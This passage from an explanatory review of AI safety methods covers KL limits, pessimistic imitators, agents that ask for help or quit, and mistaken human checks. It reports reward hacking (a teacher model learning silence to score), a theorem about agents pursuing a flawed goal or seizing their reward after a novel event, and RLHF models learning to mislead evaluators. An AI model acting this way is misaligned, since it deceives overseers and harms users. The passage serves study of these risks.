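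These ensembles, like others, miss mistakes that all their models share. Hahami and colleagues note that the formula needs uncertainty estimates that track gaps in the models' knowledge, and that a variance computed from five models has a typical error of about 71%. *RewardUQ* (2026) provides a shared framework for comparing such estimates, but leaves their effect on a chat model trained with them out of scope. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction to estimate how unreliable each reward is, and gives unreliable rewards less influence during training. It reports less exploitation of the reward model's errors.

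The same idea applies to best-of-n sampling. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n eventually gets worse as n grows, and they give a method based on rejection sampling that avoids this. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that this method is too cautious in practice because it restricts all unusual replies equally. They instead train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical replies. The network's prediction error tends to be larger on unusual replies, so they subtract a multiple of that error from the reward.

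The experiments used Llama 3.2 3B and three sets of reasoning problems. The small network was trained only on the first set. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the system chose among 512 replies.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
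| Varied reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On school mathematics, the reward model alone had reached 79.3% with fewer replies, so the penalty turned a decline into a small gain. On the harder sets, picking the most typical reply worked better than using the reward model at all, which suggests that the reward model was unreliable there. Typical replies can also be wrong. If most of the health assistant's replies repeated the same outdated advice, the penalty would favour that advice.

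### Close to an imitator but far from people

All of these methods need a reference policy, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where a trusted one would come from. Nobody has written down the clinicians' own policy, so developers use a model that has learned to imitate human text. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that keeping a model close to such an imitator does not keep it close to the people being imitated.

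Their first argument uses a Bernoulli distribution, which describes a single yes-or-no event. Suppose clinicians would never send a certain reply. The imitator has not learned this and gives the reply a probability of 0.5%, and the new policy does the same. Then

- KL(clinicians‖imitator) = −ln 0.995 ≈ 0.005, so the imitator looks excellent.
- KL(new policy‖imitator) = 0, so the new policy meets any KL limit.
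- KL(new policy‖clinicians) is infinite, because the new policy sometimes does what the clinicians never do.

The last divergence can be infinite no matter how small the first is. Training an imitator reduces the first divergence, which heavily penalises missing things people do but barely penalises giving a little probability to things they never do. Optimisation can then increase that probability. Raising it from 0.5% to near certainty gives the optimised model a KL divergence of about ln 200, or 5.3 nats, from the imitator.

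Limiting total variation distance can be worse than limiting KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more probable are those that are best for the flawed reward, even if the reference policy is the trusted people themselves. A limit of 1% would let the assistant move 1% of its probability to a reply that no clinician would send. A KL limit at least rules out any reply with zero probability under the reference policy.

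### Unprecedented events

The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. It assigns a prior weight of 2^(−L) to each policy-computing program of length L bits, then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes human actions. K(x) denotes the length in bits of the shortest program that describes x.

Now let U be the flawed objective, and let E be an event that happens for the first time. Pick any value v below the best achievable expected value of U. Theorem 1 says that some policy achieves more than v while its KL divergence from the imitator, over the rest of the agent's life, is at most about

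Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · P) + d bits,

where P is the probability that the imitator's model gave to the history so far, and d is a constant for the code that searches for good actions. The proof constructs programs that switch behaviour when E happens:

1. Take any program the imitator considers. Write a second program that acts identically until E happens and afterwards picks actions that achieve more than v.
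2. The second program is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.
3. Until E happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of human data changes this ratio.
4. The original programs' weights add up to 1, so the switching programs together have a weight of at least 2^(−Δ).
5. Once E happens, the imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the optimising policy gives it. The divergence is at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats.

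The KL penalty does not depend on how long the agent optimises. An agent could imitate people at no penalty, wait for an event E that has a short description and has never happened before, and then pursue U almost without restraint. For the health assistant, E might be the first question about a new illness. The human data contains no evidence about how people act after E, so the imitator still assigns some probability to people switching to pursuing U.

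More data helps very little. As data accumulates, the simplest event that has not yet happened can become more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Simple events keep happening for the first time, because even a very distant time step can have a short description, such as "step 10^100".

The theorem shows only that a high-scoring policy exists within the KL limit. That policy is dangerous if near-maximal scores require dangerous behaviour, which Cohen and colleagues consider plausible for a capable agent that could take control of its own reward.

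### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real model, Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text. The model played a student in a written conversation. A second copy, which was then trained with reinforcement learning, played the teacher. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

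The teacher had a strict KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, instead of a penalty. The results include three runs at each budget. The researchers discarded a fourth run at 10 nats because its teacher had not learned to earn much reward.

The teachers drifted towards saying nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5 points, and shorter turns left room for more exchanges. If a normal exchange takes 50 tokens and a silent one takes eight, a conversation can fit five normal exchanges, worth at most 5 points in total, or 32 silent ones, worth 16.

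With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it early to establish a pattern of empty replies. Each further empty reply then used little of the budget, because the base model already assigned a high probability to the pattern continuing. This teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more exchanges. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher could not make every reply empty, but it used almost all of the budget trying and had moderate success.

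GPT-3.5 Turbo then judged pairs of transcripts. It preferred the base model to the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat teacher in 84.7%. It judged the 20-nat teacher more complex or unpredictable than the base model in only 4% of comparisons.

A budget of 10 nats lets a policy settle on behaviour that the base model would produce about once in e^10, or 22,000, conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering with silence when a student says something like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the optimised teacher moved further from real people than from the base model, as in the Bernoulli example. They did not measure how often real teachers do this, so this part of the argument is plausible but untested.

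Doubling the length of the conversation while keeping the total budget the same left empty replies about as frequent at 10 nats and made them more frequent at 20, although the divergence per token had halved. Developers should therefore look at the total divergence. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over 10,000 tokens.

### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is to use a different imitator, described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person what to do.

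Suppose three models of a clinician are still plausible, and a message calls for either a referral or specific advice:

| | Refer | Advise |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Model 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The imitator refers the patient 60% of the time, gives advice 10% of the time and asks the clinician 30% of the time. As it learns which model is right, it discards the others and asks the clinician less often.

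A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. With weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01 and α = 0.05, only the first three models are plausible. If the true model of the person starts with weight w and α is below δw, it remains plausible forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

Whenever the true model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Since KL(π‖π₀) grows as π₀ gets smaller, it follows that

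KL(π‖person) ≤ KL(π‖pessimistic imitator).

A policy within 10 nats of this imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the person. The Bernoulli counterexample no longer works, because the true model assigns the forbidden reply zero probability and so the imitator does too. The new policy may have no permitted action, so it must be able to stop and ask.

This protects strongly against things the person would never do, but less well against rare mistakes. If clinicians give a dangerous reply once in a million replies, a policy within 10 nats of them could still give it about 76% of the time. Combining the pessimistic imitator with a quantilizer's limit on each action would protect better against such mistakes.

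Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that the imitator asks less and less often. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t and there are |A| possible actions, the expected sum of θ_t³ over all time is at most

|A| · α^(−3) · (24/w + 12).

The total number of questions can still be infinite. For example, if θ_t falls as 1/√t, the sum of cubes is finite, but the imitator asks about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and the total keeps growing without limit. The bound on that sum is also very large, at about 5 × 10^15 for two actions, w = 1% and α = 0.01%.

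The imitator did far better than the bound in a toy example, where it learned to choose restaurants for a travel agent's three fussy clients. It started with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 32,768 steps it queried the agent about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. It queried on roughly 4% of the steps that required a recommendation, which were about three eighths of the total. But the initial set included the true model by design, and the clients' preferences never changed.

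Nobody knows how to build this imitator at the scale of a language model, because it would have to track every plausible model of human behaviour. An ensemble might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. An ensemble can miss some of them if its members all learn the same behaviour, as the networks in CoinRun did when they all learned to run right. The guarantee also requires that one of the models match the person exactly, and setting α requires an estimate of that model's prior weight.

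### Solomonoff induction and neural networks

Theorem 1 concerns Solomonoff induction, which no real model performs. Cohen and colleagues argue that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a warning about models that reason more carefully. They also cite Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who argues that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs.

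The theorem probably doesn't predict that a policy could switch to full optimisation within the budgets used in the experiment. A budget of 20 nats is about 29 bits, and even a compact search program would probably need hundreds of bits. The silent teacher needed no search program, because a trained language model can already continue a repetitive pattern. Cohen and colleagues accept that the experiment did not test the theory's claim that near-optimal behaviour is simple because it is optimal.

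The Bernoulli argument does not depend on Solomonoff induction. A language model's softmax gives every token some probability, so it never rules out a reply that people would never write. The practical question is how large a penalty optimisation incurs for reaching such replies, and the experiment suggests that the penalty can be very small for simple, repetitive ones.

### The cost of staying close to people

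Any limit on how far a model can depart from human behaviour also blocks useful actions that people would almost never take. Cohen and colleagues say that their approach could allow performance somewhat above human level but gives no way to reach the best possible performance. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that methods such as quantilization would probably reduce performance significantly, because they restrict an agent's planning everywhere, and does not consider them worthwhile.

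The loss in performance depends on the task. If the quality of clinicians' replies followed a normal distribution and the ranking were perfect, replies from a quantilizer with q = 1% would average about 2.7 standard deviations better than the typical reply. That would be ample for questions about colds and minor injuries, but a quantilizer would be of little use for designing a drug that no chemist would think of.

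An agent can also use pessimism without imitating anyone. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that pursues a reward but chooses its actions based on a pessimistic view of the world, and defers to a human mentor less and less over time. The agent provably ends up doing at least about as well as the mentor, but the argument that it would do much better is only informal.

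## Asking for help, falling back and extending the verified region

When a detector, threshold or filter rejects a case, the system can refuse, stop partway through a task, use a fallback, or ask a mentor (a person or trusted system that shows it the right action).

Refusing works well when someone asks a single question and can easily get help elsewhere. It works less well when an agent is partway through a task, because the agent's earlier steps have already had effects. If the agent has withdrawn money from one account but not yet deposited it in another, stopping may leave the user worse off than finishing would. A mentor can supply the right action, but only if they answer in time.

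### When stopping is unsafe

A driverless car that stops in the fast lane because of an unfamiliar object may cause a crash. Engineers therefore plan the fallback together with the operational design domain, the conditions in which the car may drive. In June 2026 the United Nations' forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless cars, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft rules required manufacturers to describe this domain by geographic limits, types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic.

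When a car is about to leave its domain, for example because heavy rain has started, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip can't continue. Stopping still leaves some risk, and GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists a May 2026 proposal to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

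A self-driving car that has to stop because of rain may need to change lanes in that rain to reach the hard shoulder. The fallback therefore has to work in conditions where the normal driving system is unreliable, and the car has to start it early enough. Similarly, clinicians should test a health assistant's fallback message on the strange questions that trigger it, because ordinary questions rarely will. But a domain is much harder to describe for an assistant that accepts any text than for a car, which can measure rain and look up the type of road.

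### Agents that may quit

Language model agents often carry on when they should stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether telling agents that they may quit makes them safer. The tests used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, smart locks and patient records. The user's instructions are well meant but omit something important, and the simulator creates situations where a careless agent is likely to do harm.

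Each of 12 models attempted every task under each of three prompts. The standard prompt did not mention quitting, and a "simple" prompt added that the agent could quit at any time. A "specified" prompt required the agent to quit in certain situations, such as when it could not rule out harm from any available action or needed more information to act safely.

In one task, the user asks the agent to send all of their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note lists two addresses. With the standard prompt, the agent sent the money to the first address. With the simple prompt, it noticed the ambiguity and sent the money anyway. With the specified prompt, it quit and asked the user which address to use.

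Another language model scored every run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. On average, the specified prompt raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03, while the simple prompt raised safety by 0.17. The table compares the specified prompt with the standard one for six of the models.

| Model | Safety, standard prompt | Safety, specified prompt | Change in helpfulness | Tasks quit |
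|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | −0.31 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 1.14 | +0.06 | 19% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.27 | 0.39 | +0.15 | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | +0.03 | 0% |

Plaut, who supervised the study, points out that it had no control prompt that urged safety without offering the option to quit, so some of the gain may come from the reminder to be careful. The result for Llama 3.3 70B fits this explanation. The model quit three of the 144 tasks, which could have raised the average safety score by at most 0.06, assuming each quit raised the score from 0 to 3. The average rose by 0.12, so the rest of the gain must come from tasks the model did not quit, though it could be noise.

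The loss of helpfulness may be larger in ordinary work. Claude 4 Sonnet quit nearly three quarters of the tasks and its helpfulness score barely fell, but that score was only about 1 out of 3 with the standard prompt. Every task also had a gap in its instructions, so quitting was often reasonable. The experiment did not measure how often the quit prompt would make an agent quit a task with clear instructions.

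Adding the prompt takes almost no effort, so it is worth trying. Bonagiri and colleagues consider quitting a coarse remedy and would like agents to choose between asking a question, requesting permission and ending the task.

### The cost of human review

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and passes 2% of them to people, who spend five minutes on each. That makes 20,000 cases and about 1,670 hours of review a day. If each reviewer works six hours, the service needs about 280 reviewers a day. At the 15% rejection rate from the earlier health assistant example, it would need about 2,080.

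The need for review also rises suddenly when the inputs change. If a new illness raises the share of deferred questions from 2% to 10%, the hospital needs five times as many reviewers that day, when its clinicians are probably already busy. Patients wait longer, and the fallback has to keep them safe in the meantime.

Plaut accepts that asking for help may become impractical when each supervisor has too many agents, but argues that nobody should deploy an agent for high-stakes work without at least partial supervision. He expects commercial pressure to lead companies to do so anyway, which is one reason he also studies agents that get no help.

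If each answer from a mentor also settles similar cases, the system needs to ask for help less often as it learns.

### Learning with a mentor

Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell study when this is safe in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In their model, an agent receives an input x at each of T steps and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm. Let s(x, a) be the chance that action a avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet.

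The chance of staying safe for all T steps is the product of the chances at each step. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps safely. Most learning theory adds up the payoffs from each step instead, and this agent would score very well by that measure.

The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run minus the agent's own. Plaut, Zhu and Russell want both this regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows. The agent never observes s, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

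To learn anything about inputs on which it has not asked, the agent needs local generalisation. If m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then for any two inputs x and x′,

|s(x, m(x)) − s(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

The left side is the change in safety when the agent receives input x but copies what the mentor did for x′. With L = 0.1 and a distance of 0.02, copying lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.2 percentage points. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must be able to find the distance from a new input to the nearest relevant old one.

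### Why local generalisation is not enough

Suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe throughout, while the other is safe at the edges but slightly dangerous in the middle. The safe action is picked at random for each section, so asking about one section reveals nothing about the others. With L = 1, the wrong action causes a catastrophe one time in 40,000 on average.

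Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 times leaves at least 9,000 sections unexamined. About 900,000 inputs fall in those sections, and the agent guesses wrong on about half of them. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly e^(−450,000/40,000), or one in 77,000, although the mentor would have faced no risk of catastrophe.

The general proof lets the number of sections grow faster than the number of questions but more slowly than T. In the worst case, any agent whose share of steps spent asking for help shrinks toward zero is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

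The mentor's policy in this example becomes more complicated as T grows. Plaut, Zhu and Russell avoid the problem by assuming that the policy belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension d, the measure of complexity in Rejectron's theorem. They also assume that the inputs are not too concentrated on a few values. If they limit complexity more strictly, they can allow an adversary to choose every input.

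### The algorithm

For two possible actions, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Make a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class, and give each policy the same weight.
2. At each step, with a small probability, ask the mentor and lower the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. Choose a policy, favouring those with a better record, and see which action it proposes.
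4. Among the earlier inputs on which the agent asked because they were unfamiliar, find the nearest one where the mentor took the proposed action. If it is further away than a set distance r, ask the mentor, follow the answer and store the case. Otherwise take the proposed action.

The random questions in step 2 limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check in step 4 limits the loss from each mistake to L · r. The check uses only cases where the mentor took the proposed action, because a nearby case where the mentor acted differently is no evidence that the proposed action is safe.

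With suitable settings, and ignoring constants and logarithms, regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the input's dimension. As T grows, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question approach zero, so the agent can safely become self-sufficient.

The bound on questions is weak unless n is very small. Over a million steps, it allows questions on 10% of steps if n = 1 and 72% if n = 10. Reducing the share to 1% with n = 10 would take 10^84 steps. Like the pessimistic imitator, the algorithm also has to track a list of policies that would be far too long for a large model.

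### Mistakes that cannot be undone

This definition of regret compares the mentor and the agent on the same inputs, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the agent's own actions have led it into worse situations than the mentor would have faced. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the result to an agent that must also earn rewards, in a setting where its actions affect what happens next and nobody resets it after a mistake.

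Suppose one of two unmarked doors leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other leads to a reward of 0 forever. Without help, an agent that can learn only by trying has to guess. Some definitions of regret would count an agent behind the wrong door as a success, because no action available there does any better. The extended model runs the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting point, so an agent that chooses the wrong door loses 1 relative to the mentor at every later step.

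The proof splits the agent's loss into the loss from acting worse than the mentor would in the same situations and the loss from ending up in worse situations. The algorithm never observes s, so its behaviour can't depend on s, and the earlier guarantee holds for every s that satisfies local generalisation. The proof can therefore use an s that represents the chance of moving into particular situations, and so bound how far the agent's situations drift from the mentor's.

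The total loss is at most T + 1 times a version of the earlier regret that adds the losses at each step. That regret approaches zero, so the average loss per step does too. The number of questions now grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so with n = 10 the agent would need about 10^44 steps before it asked for help on only 1% of them.

The agent in this theorem starts with no data. Plaut and his co-authors expect that an initial set of checked cases, such as the clinicians' 3,000, could considerably reduce the number of questions the agent asks. They also acknowledge that knowing the exact distances between situations amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. In both models the mentor answers before the agent acts, so the guarantees do not cover help that comes late, as in CoinRun.

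### Exploring without a mentor

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that cannot ask for help. At each step it either commits, which means following a policy it learned earlier, or abstains and receives a reward of 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the agent observes the result only if it commits. They measure unfamiliarity as distance from a central point where committing is known to be worthwhile. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance.

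The agent needs some caution, because if very distant inputs are common enough, always committing at the first step can lead to an infinite expected loss. But caution can't help if every input is very distant, because the agent then has no safe way to find out whether committing is beneficial.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains on almost everything further than ln T from the centre, where T is the number of steps. For a million steps, that distance is about 13.8. Within that distance, the algorithm divides the space into small cubes and tracks the average reward in each. It commits in a cube until it has strong evidence that committing there loses on average, then abstains there from then on.

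For example, suppose the margin of error after k attempts is 2/√k and the size of the cube adds another 0.1. If the average reward in a cube is −0.5, the agent stops once −0.5 + 2/√k + 0.1 falls below zero, which takes 26 attempts. A health assistant that learned this way would give 26 patients answers that were harmful on average before it stopped.

For any fixed distribution of inputs, the agent's average loss per step, compared with the best possible choices, approaches zero. However, the agent does not widen its zone as it gains experience. The radius depends on the planned number of steps, so a billion steps would allow 20.7 instead of 13.8. During a run, the agent can only rule cubes out. Liaw and Plaut leave it to future work to widen the zone around cubes that have turned out well.

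They also point out that an error in this model is catastrophic only relative to T. With L = 1, committing at the edge of the zone could lose about 14. The agent can make up that loss over a million steps, whereas later successes can't make up for a patient's death.

### Widening the region while a fallback still works

Some methods for controlling robots enlarge the safe region during use. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) starts with a set of states in which the system can learn safely. The system takes measurements only there, then uses a known limit on how quickly its behaviour can change between neighbouring states to certify more states as safe. It can then learn from the larger set.

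In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) use a cautious policy as a fallback while their agent, SOOPER, looks for a better one. Before each action, SOOPER adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm to come if it takes the action and then follows the cautious policy. If the total is below a budget, it takes the action. Otherwise, it switches to the cautious policy.

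Suppose the harm budget is 10 and the harm so far is 4, ignoring the lower weight on later harm. SOOPER accepts an action if it estimates 5 units of further harm and rejects one if it estimates 7. Its estimates become less pessimistic as it gathers data, so the 7 may fall to 5, and SOOPER would then accept the action it had rejected. Roughly similarly, a driverless car should continue only while it can still reach a safe stop.

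Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, expected harm stays within the budget in every training episode. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe and that the true dynamics always lie within the model's error margins. SOOPER did better than earlier methods in simulations and also worked on real hardware. A budget for expected harm still permits a small chance of a very large harm.

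### Learning from new checks

Each time a clinician answers a deferred question, the hospital gains a checked case and can extend the verified region to questions close to that case. It shouldn't simply add these cases to the calibration set, because questions that were difficult for the assistant are not exchangeable with ordinary ones. If clinicians see only deferred questions, they will also miss mistakes the assistant makes with high confidence.

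The random questions in Plaut, Zhu and Russell's algorithm suggest a remedy: clinicians could review a random sample of the answers that the assistant gives by itself. If it gives 980,000 such answers a day, reviewing one in 1,000 at five minutes each adds about 82 hours to the 1,670 hours spent on deferred cases, an increase of about 5%.

UN News (2026) reports that the rules for driverless cars also require manufacturers to monitor performance continuously after launch and each car to record safety-relevant data. Under the draft that Sidley describes, manufacturers also investigate incidents and use them to update their list of hazards.

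Plaut suggests that agents could also learn from close calls, such as one car passing within inches of another. This is hard to combine with local generalisation, because a close call and a crash are very similar situations with very different outcomes.

### Continued training during deployment

Developers can also use new checks to retrain the system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, includes this retraining in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Its example is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. In training, two AI systems debate whether an answer is correct, and a model of human judgement picks the winner, which earns the reward. If the training succeeds, the agent is wrong in at most a small share of cases.

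That share could rise when the research questions change. To prevent this, developers continue the debates during deployment, covering every answer or action, and retrain the agent after every k steps. If the agent begins to make a new kind of mistake that the debates can expose, the training discourages it before it happens many times.

This works when each mistake does little harm. Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, is at most proportional to ρk√T. If ρ is $1 and k is 100, then ρk√T is $100,000 for a million decisions, or 10 cents per decision. For 100 million decisions, it is $1 million, or one cent per decision.

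If a single decision could cost $1 billion, bringing the average cost per decision down to $1 would take 10^22 decisions, and the company might not survive the first bad one. Buhl and colleagues say their argument does not hold when a few errors can cause great harm. Retraining corrects a mistake only after it has happened, so high-stakes uses need assurance before the system acts.

That assurance is hard to get by testing. To keep the chance of any catastrophe over a million decisions below 1%, the chance per decision must be below about one in 100 million. By the same calculation as for the clinicians' 3,000 checks, showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 300 million checks without a failure.

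Buhl and colleagues instead limit the harm a mistake can do. Their agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out only a written report. The developers then reset the datacentre, and they use the report only if it passes several further debates. A hospital could similarly let an assistant draft prescriptions that a pharmacist has to release. These measures make single mistakes less harmful, but even a model limited to a few errors could, if it behaved strategically, place them where they would do the most harm.

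## Mistaken human checks and models that behave strategically

The methods described so far rely on people's verdicts about which answers are acceptable. If some verdicts are wrong, any threshold or certificate that depends on them is wrong too, and collecting more verdicts of the same kind does not correct the error.

Suppose conformal calibration limits the health assistant's wrong answers to 2% of questions, going by the clinicians' verdicts. If the clinicians miss a third of the wrong answers and never reject a right one, they record only two thirds of the true error, which is therefore about 3%. In general, if evaluators miss a share m of the wrong answers that the system gives,

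true error = recorded error / (1 − m).

Random mistakes by evaluators can make a certificate too cautious. If the true error rate is 2% and clinicians reverse 5% of their verdicts at random, they record an error rate of 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.8%. Most answers are right, so random mistakes mainly mark right answers as wrong. The danger comes from evaluators who tend to approve wrong answers, because this lowers the recorded error rate.

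### A 10% certificate with a 20% error

Liu and colleagues measured how much the choice of labels matters for models that translate questions into database queries. They gave four such models 508 questions about 19 databases and drew 50 candidate queries per question. The system answered with the most common result if enough candidates returned it. They used conformal risk control to set this threshold so that at most 10% of all questions would get a wrong answer.

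The usual way to label an answer is to run the model's query and a reference query on one database and compare the results. This is lenient, because two queries with different meanings can return the same result by coincidence. A stricter test requires the results to match on dozens of versions of the database. Under this test, the certified systems' error was 2.7 to 10.2 percentage points higher than under the lenient labels.

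Two database experts then judged every distinct answer from two of the models without knowing how either test had labelled it. The table shows the error of the same certified systems under each set of labels.

| Model | One database | Many databases | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiYan-32B | 9.9% | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| Kwai-32B | 9.8% | 20.3% | 17.2% |

The stricter test could not safely replace the experts, because it understated one model's error and overstated the other's. The experts rejected 15–18% of the answers the test accepted, but only about 37% of those it rejected. Some of the test's errors came from defective reference queries. One query searched for a student's name in lower case when the database stored it with capitals, so it found nothing, and the test marked the model's correct answer as wrong. Liu and colleagues estimate that about 17.5% of the questions had a defective reference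 query.

The study covers one benchmark and related models, so the gap may be larger or smaller on other tasks. But the true error was about twice the stated limit even though the certificate's arithmetic was correct throughout.

### How often people approve wrong answers

The closest evidence for the health assistant comes from a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, which PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises. Twenty primary care doctors edited AI drafts of replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the doctors missed about two thirds of these errors on average. The medical reference service epocrates adds that they sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and that 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. If reviewers miss two thirds of errors, a recorded error rate of 2% means a true rate of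 6%.

Experience only partly protects evaluators from being misled by wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Having clinicians write down their own answer before seeing the assistant's might reduce this effect, though it would take much more of their time.

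An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge AI answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. The reported figures imply that participants approved about 53% of the wrong answers when they saw only the answer, 58% when they also saw an argument for it, and 47% when they saw arguments both for and against it. Every group therefore approved around half of the wrong answers. The differences between groups could partly be chance, because each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers.

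People become more careful when they find out they were wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that always argued for the wrong answer. The chatbot persuaded them 21% of the time if they learned the correct answer after each conversation, and 48% of the time if they did not.

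Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) describes similar experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave. In one of them, participants followed 79.8% of the chatbot's wrong answers, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that a cash bonus and immediate feedback increased how often people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%. Clinicians who approve an answer seldom learn what happened to the patient, so they are more like the groups that received no feedback.

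These rates come from artificial tasks with many more errors than a good assistant would make. A hospital can measure its own miss rate by slipping known errors into the answers that clinicians review. Waiting for natural errors takes much longer. If the true error rate is 3% and clinicians record 2%, a careful second review of 1,000 answers would find only about ten wrongly approved answers.

### Better models and less obvious mistakes

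A miss rate measured on one model may underestimate the rate for the next. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested how well raters could judge answers from the accompanying explanations. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to score among the lowest on this test, mainly because raters found it harder to recognise those models' wrong answers.

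Training on people's preferences had a similar effect in one small model. Zhu and colleagues looked at wrong answers to school mathematics problems that raters had misjudged when they saw no explanation. Raters recognised 72% of these errors when shown explanations the model wrote before preference training, and 60% when shown explanations it wrote afterwards. Most of the raters were AI models, whose verdicts agreed only moderately with those of 19 students. Rewording the explanations did not generally help, but it did help to add outside information, such as the results of fact-checking or of comparing several solutions to the same problem.

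Training can also increase the miss rate directly, because a reply that wrongly wins approval gets the same reward as a good one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that models trained on human approval learned to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that in that study, human-judged performance rose by 9.4 points while true performance fell by 1.8. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, correctness rose and the share of wrong answers that people approved grew much less. Models can learn to mislead evaluators without planning to, because training reinforces whatever evaluators approve.

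### Behaviour that depends on being checked

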